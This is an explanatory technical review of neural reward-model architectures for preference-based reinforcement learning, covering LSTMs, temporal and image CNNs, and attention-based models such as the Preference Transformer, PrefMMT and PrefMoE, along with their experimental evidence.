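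Models with memory do less well on reward error. On Timer, the Embedding Space LSTM had a mean squared reward error of 101.8, although the true reward is always −1, 0 or 1. Its extracted rewards add up to a fairly accurate return, so by RUDDER's theorem they would do little harm without discounting. But Early and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99. With that discount, a false reward of 35 followed five steps later by one of −35 gives the agent a net gain of 1.7.

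Putting the rewards on the training path cut the Timer error from 101.8 to 0.263, which supports doing so, but the per-step network's error was still lower, at 0.217. The Instance Space LSTM also recovered step rewards no better than the per-step network on Moving and Lunar Lander, although its returns on both were much better. It was clearly better only on Key and Charger. With the skip connection, its errors were well below the per-step network's on all four navigation tasks and about equal on Lunar Lander.

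A low return error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the right rewards. The per-step network's small reward error on Key doesn't show that it learned the task either, because most steps in a random walk earn no reward, and a model that predicts roughly zero is accurate on all of those steps.

A simpler experiment separates the effect of memory from the rest of the task. It used bags of 10 to 20 items, with no agent. In one dataset, each item gave a switch's position and a value, and the reward was the value whenever the switch was on. The per-step network learned this easily. In another, each item gave a value and the amount a dial turned, but not the dial's position. The reward was the dial's current position times the item's value. The per-step network's return error on this dataset was 5.49, compared with 0.43 for the Embedding Space LSTM and about 0.12 for the other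 two.

### What the hidden state contained

The hidden state had only two numbers, so Early and colleagues could plot it and compare it with the true hidden variable. In the best run of the CSC model on Timer, the points lay along a curve in order of time, with a gap around step 50, when the treasure's reward changes sign. On Key, the points where the agent had the key were separate from those where it didn't. The points were also split by the agent's horizontal position, which reflects its starting zone, although which of the two zones it starts in does not affect the reward.

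They then gave the model handwritten trajectories, including one that moved in and out of the treasure zone around the critical moment. On Timer, the predicted reward took two steps instead of one to switch from negative to positive, and the hidden state followed the movements less clearly near the switch. The LSTMs without the skip connection had less orderly hidden states.

These plots are better evidence than the return errors do provide that the CSC model had found the right variable, rather than some other quantity that happens to predict returns. However, they show only the best of ten runs for each task, chosen by how well the model had reconstructed the rewards. With human labels, nobody would know the true rewards, so runs could not be chosen this way.

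Training was also unreliable on Lunar Lander. Many runs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, close to the per-step network's 2.3. The stuck models predicted negative rewards for more steps and offset them with positive rewards that were too large. Early and colleagues knew that the true rewards were never negative, so they changed the output layer to discourage negative predictions. This helped at once, but some runs still failed, and the researchers left the worse half of the runs out of the results. Someone learning from human judgements often won't know the sign of the reward, but they could still spot the failed runs because the return error stays high.

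### Wrong labels

Early and colleagues swapped between 0% and 50% of the return labels between trajectories to imitate mistakes by human judges. Swapping assigns labels to the wrong trajectories without changing the distribution of labels. The CSC model usually remained the most accurate of the four models on the four navigation tasks. By nearly every measure, at least 30% of its labels had to be swapped before it was as inaccurate as a per-step network with perfect labels. The exception was the reward error on Timer, where the effect of swapping was hard to predict.

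So a model with the right structure can learn more from quite noisy labels than a model without it can from clean ones. But swapped labels are random errors, which partly average out over thousands of trajectories. If people consistently overrate an energetic gait, that bias will be in every label and won't average out, and a network with memory will fit it as readily as a genuine preference.

### From return labels to rankings

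None of these models learned from rankings. Each label was the exact return of a whole trajectory, which is much more information than a person can normally provide. In Key, a return can be any whole number from 0 to 100, so one label can carry up to 6.7 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two clips. Return labels also fix the zero point of the reward, because adding 0.1 to every step of a 100-step trajectory raises the predicted return by 10, and the loss penalizes the error. Early and colleagues acknowledged that people find rankings easier to give and suggested replacing the squared error with a loss that compares trajectories.

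Kim and colleagues made that change the following year. They reimplemented the CSC Instance Space LSTM, doubled its hidden dimensions and trained it on pairs of 100-step segments with the Bradley–Terry loss. The architecture needs no other modification, because it already outputs a reward at every step. The segment score is still a plain sum,

R(σ) = Σ r̂(s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ),

and it enters the Bradley–Terry model as before. In the ring example, the two clips reach the treasure with different hidden states, so their sums can differ and the loss can fall.

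Unlike an MLP, an LSTM can count the steps since the start of a segment, so its reward could include an extra amount that depends only on that count, such as 0.5 at step 10. Both segments in a pair would receive the same extra amount, which would cancel in the Bradley–Terry loss because the loss depends only on the difference between their total rewards. More preference labels would therefore not remove it, though regularisation and small initial weights probably keep it small in practice.

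It is also unclear how accurately an LSTM recovers step rewards from preferences. Kim and colleagues measured how well agents performed when trained on their LSTM's rewards, not how accurate those rewards were. On most tasks, these agents scored lower than agents trained with their Preference Transformer. The reconstruction results on the five tasks relied on thousands of exact returns, so they don't show how well the architecture works with a few hundred choices between clips.

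### State-space models

State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network. In their basic form, the update is linear,

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ,

and the output is a linear function of hₜ. Because there is no tanh or gate between one hidden state and the next, a computer can process all the steps of a training sequence in parallel, whereas an LSTM has to go through them in order. The matrices in early versions are the same at every step. As *Mamba as Decision Maker* (2024) explains, the Mamba architecture lets its main parameters change from step to step. That gives it some control over what it stores and what it drops, similar to the gates of an LSTM.

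*Mamba as Decision Maker* uses this architecture in offline reinforcement learning to choose actions, not to predict rewards. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a state-space model as a reward model on ranked trajectories. The gain in speed would be small for 100-step segments but would matter more for whole AntMaze episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Whole episodes would also let the model use early events that a short segment cuts off.

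## What do convolutional networks contribute?

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small sets of learned weights, called filters, across its input, and each filter responds wherever the input matches its pattern. Unlike a recurrent network, it has no hidden state to carry information forward from earlier time steps.

Reward models use two kinds of convolutional neural network (CNN). One moves its filters across the pixels of an image, so the model can work from pictures without being given joint angles and velocities. The other moves its filters along the time steps of a trajectory, which lets the model take into account a limited number of earlier time steps.

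### Reading the screen in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used a convolutional reward model in their second set of experiments, in which an agent learned seven Atari games from the screen. The model takes four consecutive greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels and passes them through four convolutional layers of 16 filters each. The filters measure 7 × 7 pixels in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second and 3 × 3 in the last two, with strides of 3, 2, 1 and 1. A layer of 64 units combines the results, and a single output gives the reward.

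Convolution keeps such a network small. A first-layer filter has 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 weights and applies them across the whole screen, so a filter that has learned to detect a ball in one corner also detects it in the others. The 16 filters have 3,136 weights in total, whereas connecting all 28,224 input values directly to 64 units, as an MLP would, takes 1.8 million. By the fourth layer, each unit responds to a patch of 43 × 43 pixels, about a quarter of the screen.

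Even so, the network can easily memorise a few thousand labels. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer, dropout, which switches off a random half of those values during training, and a penalty on large weights. They adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also blacked out the score, because the network could otherwise work out the reward from the change in score between frames.

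People gave 5,500 labels per game on clips of 25 steps (1.7 seconds), compared with 700 labels in the robot tasks. Agents trained on labels from a scripted teacher matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, but not in Breakout or Space Invaders. Human labels mostly worked as well as scripted ones or slightly worse. In the driving game Enduro they worked better than the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. Christiano and colleagues also used about 1,300 labels to teach an agent to stay level with other cars in Enduro. It did so for much of an episode, but changes in the background confused it, which doesn't happen when the input is a list of joint angles.

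### Frame stacking is a four-step memory

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Two frames show its direction and speed, and three show whether it has just bounced. Stacking frames is a simple way to give the network this information, and it makes the reward a function of the last four observations:

r̂ₜ = f(oₜ₋₃, oₜ₋₂, oₜ₋₁, oₜ).

With frame stacking, the hidden state h is the last three frames, and the update rule δ, which is not learned, drops the oldest frame and adds the newest. At 15 observations per second, the memory covers about a quarter of a second, and anything that left the screen earlier than that no longer affects the reward. Stacking would therefore solve the Key task only if the agent reached the treasure within three steps of the key.

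The first layer has separate weights for each of the four frames and adds the results, so the later layers have no time dimension. The network is still a per-step model, but each step covers four frames. It isn't clear how much stacking frames helps the reward model, because Christiano and colleagues tested single-frame comparisons only on the robot tasks.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reused the network on nine games with up to 6,800 labels. They added noise to the pixels and penalised large predicted rewards to limit memorisation. Giving the network the agent's action as an extra input did not improve performance, perhaps because the screen soon shows its effect.

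They also tried to reduce the number of labels needed to learn visual features. Starting from filters trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, helped slightly in a few games, but sharing weights between the reward model and the policy made training unstable. More recent work relies much more on pretrained vision. *HALO* (2025), a reward model for robot navigation, processes one camera image with DINO-v2, a large pretrained image network whose weights stay fixed. It draws the path that a candidate action would take onto the image as a mask, which a small trainable CNN uses to determine which parts of the image matter. The preferences concern actions rather than trajectory segments, and the model has no memory.

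### Crowd labels against scripted labels

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues ran a larger check on human labels for image input. They collected 2,000 labelled pairs from crowd workers for each of five Atari games and trained a CNN with three convolutional layers on them. They then trained an offline learner, Conservative Q-Learning, on recorded play of medium quality. The table gives the average game score and standard deviation over three runs.

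| Game | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Crowd labels have the higher average in all five games, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that the game's score doesn't reflect. But in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the lead is at most 2.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The lead is about five times its standard error in Breakout. In Qbert it is a little over twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with three runs. Yuan and colleagues also describe the crowd-label results as comparable to those with the true reward. That fits Enduro, Pong and Qbert better than Breakout,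 where the crowd-label average is less than half the true-reward average, although the true-reward runs there varied enormously.

Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, had found that human labels did clearly worse than scripted ones in Breakout. Their labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. The agent could discover this trick because it learned by playing. An offline learner mostly stays close to recorded play, which may be why crowd labels caused no such trouble for Yuan and colleagues.

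These results don't help to choose between architectures, because Yuan and colleagues never compared the CNN with the MLP or the transformer on the same input. They used the CNN for images and the other two for lists of numbers. They used their Atari test to compare sources of labels, and its scores can't be compared with their locomotion results because the task, the input and the offline learner all differ.

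### Convolution along time

For a trajectory, let xₜ be the list of numbers that describes the state and action at step t. A one-dimensional convolution with a filter of width 3 computes

yₜ = ReLU(W₀xₜ + W₁xₜ₋₁ + W₂xₜ₋₂ + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The same weights apply at every t. The filter is causal, meaning that it uses no later steps, and zeros stand in for the missing steps at the start of a segment. With a width of 1, this is an ordinary per-step layer, so an MLP is a temporal CNN that looks back zero steps.

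A single filter of width 3 can distinguish the two clips in the four-cell ring, which no MLP can tell apart. Its weights can be set so that it adds 1 if the agent is at the treasure now, adds 1 if the agent was at the key two steps ago, and always subtracts 1. After the ReLU, the output is 1 at the last step of clip 1 and 0 at every other step of both clips. If the reward is five times this output, the clips score 5 and 0, as they did when h was an extra input.

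This filter would miss the connection if the agent took one extra step between the key and the treasure. Covering a longer span requires more layers. Each plain layer of width 3 adds two steps, so L layers cover 1 + 2L steps, and 50 layers cover 101 steps, about the length of a typical segment.

Dilated convolution covers the same span with far fewer layers. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, describe a standard version. A filter with dilation d reads steps t, t − d and t − 2d instead of three neighbours, and therefore extends the span by 2d. If the dilation doubles from layer to layer, six layers cover

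1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 127 steps.

No step falls through the gaps, because each value that a higher layer reads already summarises several neighbouring steps from the layer below.

| Layers of width 3 | Steps covered, plain | Steps covered, dilation doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 6 | 13 | 127 |
| 9 | 19 | 1,023 |

Nine dilated layers would cover a whole 1,000-step AntMaze episode. Dilation also reduces the number of weights, which matters when there are only a few hundred labels. On Hopper, with 14 input numbers and 64 filters per layer, six dilated layers have about 64,000 weights, compared with about 605,000 for 50 plain layers.

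The exact span depends on how the layers are grouped. Bai and colleagues put two convolutions with the same dilation in each block and add a shortcut that sums the block's input and output. With convolutions of width 3, five such blocks cover 125 steps and six cover 253.

### Compared with an LSTM and with attention

All these networks use the same weights at every step, so training on a stumble at step 10 helps the model recognise one at step 70. They differ in how they use earlier steps. A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each delay, such as "two steps ago". An LSTM has one update rule and must learn what information to keep. Attention, the mechanism inside a transformer, uses the content of the steps to compute how much each one counts.

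Convolutional filters work well for patterns with a regular rhythm, such as the alternation of legs in a gait. They work less well for an event that can happen at any time, because the network has to learn to pass information about the event through several layers for every possible delay.

A convolutional network can only respond to a fixed number of recent steps, so one that covers 127 steps misses anything earlier, however important. According to *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (2023), temporal CNNs can approximate a wide range of relationships if the influence of old inputs fades with time. An event like picking up a key breaks this condition, since it matters as much after 500 steps as after five. An LSTM can also forget earlier steps, but it has no fixed limit. The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues has one, because its input has a maximum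 length.

Convolution's clearest advantage over an LSTM is in training. Each convolutional layer can process all the steps of a segment at once instead of in order. Gradients also take a shorter path from step 90 back to step 10, passing through six layers in the dilated network instead of 80 updates in an LSTM. Bai and colleagues note that the shorter path avoids the vanishing or exploding gradients that make recurrent networks hard to train.

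Attention also processes all steps in parallel and links any two steps directly, but it compares every step with every other. This takes up to 10,000 comparisons per layer for 100 steps and a million for 1,000, whereas a convolutional layer's computation grows only in proportion to the length. For 100-step segments, though, speed is a weak reason to prefer one design over the other, as it was for state-space models.

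An LSTM needs less memory than a temporal CNN once the reward model is in use. To score each new step, the LSTM has to store only its hidden state, while the CNN has to store the last 127 steps. The difference is small for joint angles and larger for images. It hardly matters in the offline procedure, where the reward model labels a stored dataset once.

### The missing comparison

A short search of research papers found no reward model that applies temporal convolution to ranked trajectories, and no comparison of such a model with a recurrent or transformer one. It also found no reward model for ranked trajectories that uses 3D convolution, in which the filters move through a video along its height, width and time. A longer search might find examples of either. A 3D network can keep the time dimension through many layers and so cover a whole clip, unlike a network that takes a stack of four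 frames. Bai and colleagues compared convolutional with recurrent networks, but on music, text and artificial memory tests, which are poor evidence about learning a reward from a few hundred human choices.

The closest work does not use convolution to model time. *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer reward model to score dance sequences, even though dance is highly rhythmic. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), convolutional blocks process each image, and the model scores the whole episode so far. Human raters compared moments within the same episode instead of two separate clips. Convolution over pixels can be combined with any kind of memory.

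Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by training a dilated CNN in place of the transformer on Kim and colleagues' labelled pairs of 100-step segments, with the rest of the offline procedure unchanged. They could also vary the number of steps the network sees at once from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and so on up to 127, holding the number of weights roughly constant. With a span of 1 step, the model is an MLP. If the agent's score stopped improving at 7 steps, the labels would mostly reflect short movements that a single state doesn't show clearly, and a long memory would add little. If the score kept rising up to 127 steps, that would be much better evidence that people's judgements depend on events far back in the clip.

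## How do transformers assign reward within a trajectory?

To score a step, a transformer uses self-attention to compute how much each earlier step should contribute, based on the content of those steps. It has no hidden state to carry information forward and no separate filter weight for each delay. Vaswani and colleagues built the first transformer around self-attention in 2017, for translating text.

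### Self-attention and the causal mask

Each step enters the layer as a list of numbers called an embedding. Three learned matrices turn the embedding into three further lists: a query, a key and a value. (This key has nothing to do with the one in the Key task.) The query of step i stands for the information that would help to interpret that step, the key of step t for the kind of information that step t holds, and the value for the information itself. The layer takes the dot product of the query and the key, which is large when the two lists match, and a softmax function turns these products into positive weights that sum to 1:

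αᵢₜ = exp(qᵢ·kₜ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d).

The output for step i is the weighted average Σₜ αᵢₜvₜ. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query, stops the products from growing with d.

In the Key task, suppose the query of the treasure step scores 3 against the step where the agent picked up the key and 0 against three other steps. The pickup then gets a weight of e³/(e³ + 3) = 0.87. The formula doesn't include the distance between the two steps, so the same learned parameters can handle a pickup two steps ago or eighty steps ago. But the weight falls as the number of other steps grows. With 99 other steps instead of three, a score of 3 gives the pickup a weight of only 0.17, and the score has to be about 7 for the weight to exceed 0.9.

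The causal mask adds minus infinity to the score of every step after i, so those steps get zero weight in the sum. In the four-cell ring, attention with no mask and no information about order would give the two clips equal totals, just as an MLP does. With the mask, the pickup can affect the treasure step in clip 1, where it comes earlier, but not in clip 2, where it comes later.

The mask only separates earlier steps from later ones. To record how long ago a step occurred, transformers add a positional embedding, a learned list of numbers for each place in the sequence. A transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel and then applies a small feed-forward network to each step.

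### The Preference Transformer, step by step

The reward model of Kim and colleagues turns a 100-step segment into one score as follows:

1. A linear layer turns every state and every action into a token of 256 numbers, and layer normalisation rescales each token to a standard mean and spread. A segment of 100 steps gives 200 tokens.
2. The model adds a positional embedding, which the state and action of the same time step share.
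3. A causal transformer with one layer and four heads processes the tokens. For each time step t, it outputs an embedding xₜ that depends only on states and actions up to t.
4. Linear maps turn each xₜ into a query and a key of 256 numbers each, and a value. The value is a single number, and this number is the reward r̂ₜ.
5. A single attention head without a mask combines the rewards, so a query at any step can match a key at any other step, earlier or later. The average of its outputs is the segment's score, which enters the Bradley–Terry model.

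Kim and colleagues call the last two steps the preference attention layer. For a segment of H steps, its output at step i is zᵢ = Σₜ αᵢₜr̂ₜ, and the score is

(1/H) Σᵢ zᵢ = Σₜ wₜr̂ₜ, where wₜ = (1/H) Σᵢ αᵢₜ.

The importance weight wₜ is the average attention that step t receives from all the steps in the segment. Each query's attention sums to 1, so the importance weights also sum to 1. In the following three-step example, the rewards are 0, 2 and 0.

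| | Attention to step 1 | Attention to step 2 | Attention to step 3 | Output zᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query of step 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| Query of step 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Query of step 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.6 |

The bottom row holds the three importance weights and the segment's score.

The score is therefore a weighted average of the rewards, whereas an MLP or LSTM reward model adds them up. If attention is equal everywhere, each weight in a 100-step segment is 0.01, and the model matches the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with all rewards divided by 100. The network can compensate by outputting larger rewards.

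With weighting, a label pushes each reward in proportion to its weight instead of equally, so step 2 in the example gets eight times as large a push as either neighbour. But the network has to learn both the weights and the rewards from the same comparisons, and different combinations can fit those comparisons equally well. For example, equal weights with rewards of 0, 4.8 and 0 also give a score of 1.6, but an agent would then receive 4.8 for the middle step instead of 2.

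Kim and colleagues trained the model for 10,000 gradient steps on batches of 256 pairs, with a learning rate of 0.0001. With 1,000 labels, the model saw each labelled pair about 2,560 times. Dropout of 10% and a small penalty on large weights limit memorisation. Training on 1,000 labels took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. Kim and colleagues used the same settings for all the fixed datasets, and note that more attention layers and longer training can improve the results. For the Hopper backflips, they used three layers with eight heads.

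Even in the one-layer version, the attention matrices alone have about 390,000 weights, compared with about 70,000 in the whole MLP baseline on Hopper. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) objects to this added complexity and to tying the reward model to one architecture. Its method instead estimates which states matter from the attention in a separate transformer that models the environment, so the reward model can stay simple.

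### What the agent receives

After training, Kim and colleagues label the dataset with a sliding window. To score step t, they feed the transformer the 100 steps that end at t and keep only the last reward, r̂ₜ. The learning algorithm treats r̂ₜ as an ordinary reward and never uses the importance weights.

Computing r̂ₜ requires only the causal layer and one linear map, because the queries and keys of the preference attention layer affect the weights but not the rewards. When it supplies rewards to an agent, the Preference Transformer is therefore a causal network with one output per step, like an LSTM whose input is limited to the last 100 steps. The preference attention layer affects the agent only by shaping the learned rewards during training.

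This creates a mismatch. The labels constrain the weighted average of the rewards, but the agent maximises their plain (discounted) sum. The two can rank behaviour differently:

| Segment | Rewards | Weights | Weighted score | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 0 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | any that sum to 1 | 1.0 | 3 |

The weighted scores differ by 0.6, so the model predicts that a person prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.6) = 0.65. If the person does prefer A, the loss is small. But an agent choosing between the two behaviours receives a reward of 3 for B and 2 for A, so it learns B.

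The weighted score equals the average reward plus Σ(wₜ − 1/H)r̂ₜ. For A, this is 0.67 + 0.93, and for B it is 1 + 0. The extra term is zero if the weights are equal or unrelated to the rewards. It is large if the weight is concentrated on steps with unusually high or low rewards, so sharp spikes in the weights create the greatest risk of a reversal. It is unclear how often reversals happen in trained models, but they would be easy to count by computing both scores for every labelled pair and checking how often they favour different segments. Kim and colleagues' agents did well in most of their tests, so the mismatch can't do severe harm on those tasks.

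Simply keeping the weights would not fix this problem. The weight of a step depends on later steps, which have not happened yet when an agent needs its reward. A recorded dataset does contain the later steps, but each step belongs to up to 100 different windows and has a different weight in each. The weights also show only how important a step is relative to others in its segment, because they sum to 1 however eventful the segment is. Kim and colleagues suggest, as future work, using the weights to choose more informative pairs for labelling or to stabilise Q-learning by weighting its updates.

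The window also changes how much history goes into each reward. In training, the reward at the first position uses one step of history and the reward at the last position uses all 100. From the hundredth step of an episode on, the agent receives rewards only from the last position, but no label applies to that position alone. One advantage is that a full window avoids a problem with LSTMs that read a whole episode, which can add a spurious bonus that depends on the step count. With a full window, any bonus tied to position is the same at every step, so it distorts the agent's choices much less.

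### Evidence on the gap between segments and steps

Even if all the steps count equally, the labels constrain only a segment's total reward, while the agent learns from single steps. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch. They learned a function A(s, a), which plays the same role as a per-step reward, from preferences between 64-step segments. They compared two ways of training a policy to imitate the recorded actions. One weights each action by exp[A(s, a)/λ], where λ sets how strongly high values count. The other gives every action in a segment the same weight, exp[A(σ)/λ], where A(σ) is the sum of A(s, a) over the segment.

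Taranovic and colleagues tested segment weights and step weights on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with labels from a trained expert policy. With 500 labels and a transformer as the value model, the policies succeeded in 78% of attempts with segment weights and 63% with step weights. With an MLP, the figures were 78% and 67%. They also trained the transformer once and then computed the weights over progressively shorter stretches. Success fell from 78% at 64 steps to 76% at 32, 70% at 16 and 64% at 8. The value model was the same each time, so the drop must come from using its output on stretches shorter than those it was trained on.

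However, Taranovic and colleagues collected their data with four policies of different quality, so good and bad actions came in long runs, which favoured segment weights. They expect step weights to do better if quality varies from one action to the next. Their method also can't separate good actions from bad ones within a segment, because it imitates all of them equally.

This experiment does not measure how much dropping importance weights hurts performance, because its segment score never used them. Measuring that would require training a Preference Transformer with every weight fixed at 1/100 and comparing the resulting agents with those from the ordinary version. The MLP and LSTM baselines of Kim and colleagues both weight rewards equally, but they also use different networks from the Preference Transformer, so comparing them with it does not isolate the effect of the weights.

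### What the weights showed on AntMaze

Kim and colleagues plotted the reward and the importance weight over time for two segments from the large AntMaze. In one, the ant makes its way to the goal, and in the other, it struggles in a corner and flips over. The weight spiked when the successful ant turned right towards the goal and when the other ant flipped.

Unlike the reward, the weight did not track progress. A high weight means that the step's reward counts heavily, not that the behaviour was good. A low reward with a high weight pulls the whole score down, as it should for a flip. Kim and colleagues published more examples as videos, with the weight shown as a coloured border, and concluded that the layer captures events critical to human decisions.

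Two segments can illustrate that claim but are too few to establish it. An ant in a maze is always turning, slipping or bumping into something, so an observer can usually find an event near any spike. The plots come with no count of how many spikes had no event nearby, or how many events had no spike. The weights could also look very different in a second model with the same accuracy, because the network can offset a change in the weights with a change in the rewards.

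A weight is also hard to interpret as the importance of step t, because it belongs to xₜ, which mixes information from all the steps up to t. A spike at step 60 could reflect information that the causal layer carried forward from step 40.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also consider the weights hard to interpret, because the labels cover whole trajectories. They plotted learned rewards for a task where a robot arm closes a box. The MLP's rewards were almost flat, while the Preference Transformer's varied more but were still far from the true reward. This too is a single example, and it shows the rewards rather than the weights.

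Their own method computes the weights from an expert demonstration instead of learning them from the labels. It measures the distance dₜ from each step to the most similar step in the demonstration and sets wₜ in proportion to exp(−dₜ/τ), where a small τ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. The network can then no longer offset a change in the weights with a change in the rewards. But the method needs a demonstration, and it gives little weight to decisive mistakes. An expert ant never flips over, so a flip would be far from every demonstrated step and would get little weight, whereas the Preference Transformer's weights spiked when its ant flipped.

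None of this evidence tests whether the weights match what people used to decide. Kim and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people playing video games took longer and moved their eyes more at important moments, but those people were choosing their next move, not comparing two clips as labellers do. A better test would be to ask labellers to mark the moment that decided each comparison, then check over several hundred segments whether the weights peak there more often than those of a model trained on shuffled labels.

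### PrefMMT separates states from actions

The Preference Transformer puts states and actions into one sequence, although they are different kinds of data with their own patterns over time. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), short for preference multimodal transformer, instead processes them in two separate streams. It then joins the streams, because people often judge how states and actions fit together, for example whether a gripper's force suits the object it is holding.

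Each stream passes through its own three-layer causal transformer. The state stream can pick up patterns such as steady progress, and the action stream patterns such as smooth or jerky movement. Cross-attention then connects the streams. It works like self-attention, except that the queries come from one stream and the keys and values from the other:

zₜ(state) = Σⱼ αₜⱼ vⱼ(action), for steps j up to t,

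where αₜⱼ depends on the match between the state query at t and the action key at j. A matching operation runs from actions to states. When Hopper starts to topple, for instance, its state query can pick out the torque that tipped it several steps earlier. After further processing, the network averages the two streams into one reward per step.

In the Preference Transformer, any state token can already draw on any earlier action token, so Zhao and colleagues' claim that earlier sequence models ignore the difference between states and actions is too strong for this model. But its single causal layer has to learn patterns within states, patterns within actions and the links between them all at once.

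PrefMMT scores a segment by adding up its rewards, without explicit importance weights. Each reward counts equally in the arithmetic, but Zhao and colleagues argue that this isn't really an equal sum, because attention has already weighted the information behind each reward.

PrefMMT compares segments by the plain sum of their rewards, which removes the mismatch between weighted and plain sums. With rewards of (0, 2, 0) for segment A and (1, 1, 1) for segment B, it would predict that a person prefers B with probability 0.73. If the person chose A, the loss would be large, and training would change the rewards that the agent later receives. PrefMMT still has the gap between segment totals and single steps that Taranovic and colleagues studied. It also uses a sliding window and keeps only the last reward, so the amount of history still differs between training and use.

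When Zhao and colleagues removed either the two separate encoders or the cross-attention, the average result fell by 10 to 19 points in locomotion, AntMaze and robot-arm tasks. Both parts therefore help, but removing either one also makes the network smaller. Showing that separating states and actions matters would require a comparison with a single-stream network of the same size, which neither test provides. The comparison with the Preference Transformer has a similar problem, since PrefMMT has more layers and a different score as well as separate streams.

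Zhao and colleagues also plotted attention, for one success and one failure in each of two tasks: AntMaze and one where a robot arm closes a window. In the AntMaze failure, attention among the ant's actions rose sharply at step 53, when the ant flipped, and stayed high until step 84 while it struggled on the ground. In the window task, attention between states and actions rose when the arm reached for the handle and again when it began to push. In the failed attempt, it rose as the arm swung aimlessly. With only four segments, these plots have the same limits as those of Kim and colleagues. They are also less direct evidence of how the model decides, because this attention does not measure how much each step's reward counts toward the score.

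### PrefMoE mixes four ways of scoring

The models described so far fit one reward function to all the labels. That is reasonable if one careful person supplied the labels, but crowd workers may apply different standards. If some prefer a stable gait and others prefer speed, a single model learns a compromise that may suit neither group.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends PrefMMT with a mixture of experts. It keeps one shared pair of encoders for states and actions but uses four cross-attention encoders as the experts, each with its own weights and its own reward for every step. Yuan and colleagues reason that annotators mostly agree on what happened, such as whether the robot completed the task, but differ on how to judge subtler qualities such as smoothness and efficiency.

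A router decides how much each expert counts. It averages the outputs of the two shared encoders over the whole trajectory and passes the result through a small two-layer network with a softmax. This gives four shares g₁ to g₄ that sum to 1. The reward at step t is

r̂ₜ = g₁r̂ₜ¹ + g₂r̂ₜ² + g₃r̂ₜ³ + g₄r̂ₜ⁴,

where the superscripts number the experts. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and the experts' rewards for a step are 1, −1, 0 and 2, the combined reward is 0.8. The segment's score is again the plain sum over its steps. With only one expert, the model is identical to PrefMMT.

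Without further constraints, the router tends to settle on one expert. An expert that does slightly better early on gets a larger share, so it also gets more training and improves faster. Yuan and colleagues found that this happened within 1,000 passes through the data. To prevent it, they add a balancing term to the loss:

0.01 × Σₖ (ḡₖ − 1/4)²,

where ḡₖ is expert k's average share over a batch of trajectories. If one expert takes everything, the sum is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.0075. That is small beside the loss of 0.69 from guessing a preference, but evidently enough.

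The balancing term keeps all four experts in use but does not make them differ from one another. It is zero both when each expert alone handles a quarter of the trajectories and when every trajectory gets an equal mix of all four. Yuan and colleagues say that, on one Hopper dataset, one expert seems to specialise in stable gait and another in forward progress. Confirming this impression would require a test on segments chosen to separate the two criteria.

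PrefMoE's router receives only the trajectory, with no information about who labelled it. If one annotator prefers segment 1 and another prefers segment 2 of the same pair, the model has to make the same prediction for both. Its best prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69 on each label, the same as for a single model. Yuan and colleagues use this kind of conflict to motivate their method, but the mixture can't resolve it. The mixture can help if people judge different kinds of behaviour by different criteria, such as balance when a robot is stumbling and speed when it is running well. To learn how annotators differ, the model would need the annotator's identity, or some of their earlier choices, as an input.

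Routing each trajectory separately has another drawback. The router can weight the experts differently for the two segments in a pair, so one score may come mainly from an expert on balance and the other from an expert on speed. The Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other as if they were on the same scale, but only training on the labels pushes the experts towards a common scale.

The router also reintroduces some of the mismatch between training and use. In training, one set of shares applies to a whole segment and depends on its later steps. When PrefMoE assigns rewards to an agent's training data, it computes new shares for every window and keeps only the window's last reward. A hundred consecutive rewards can therefore come from a hundred slightly different mixtures, and the sum of such rewards was never fitted to the preference labels.

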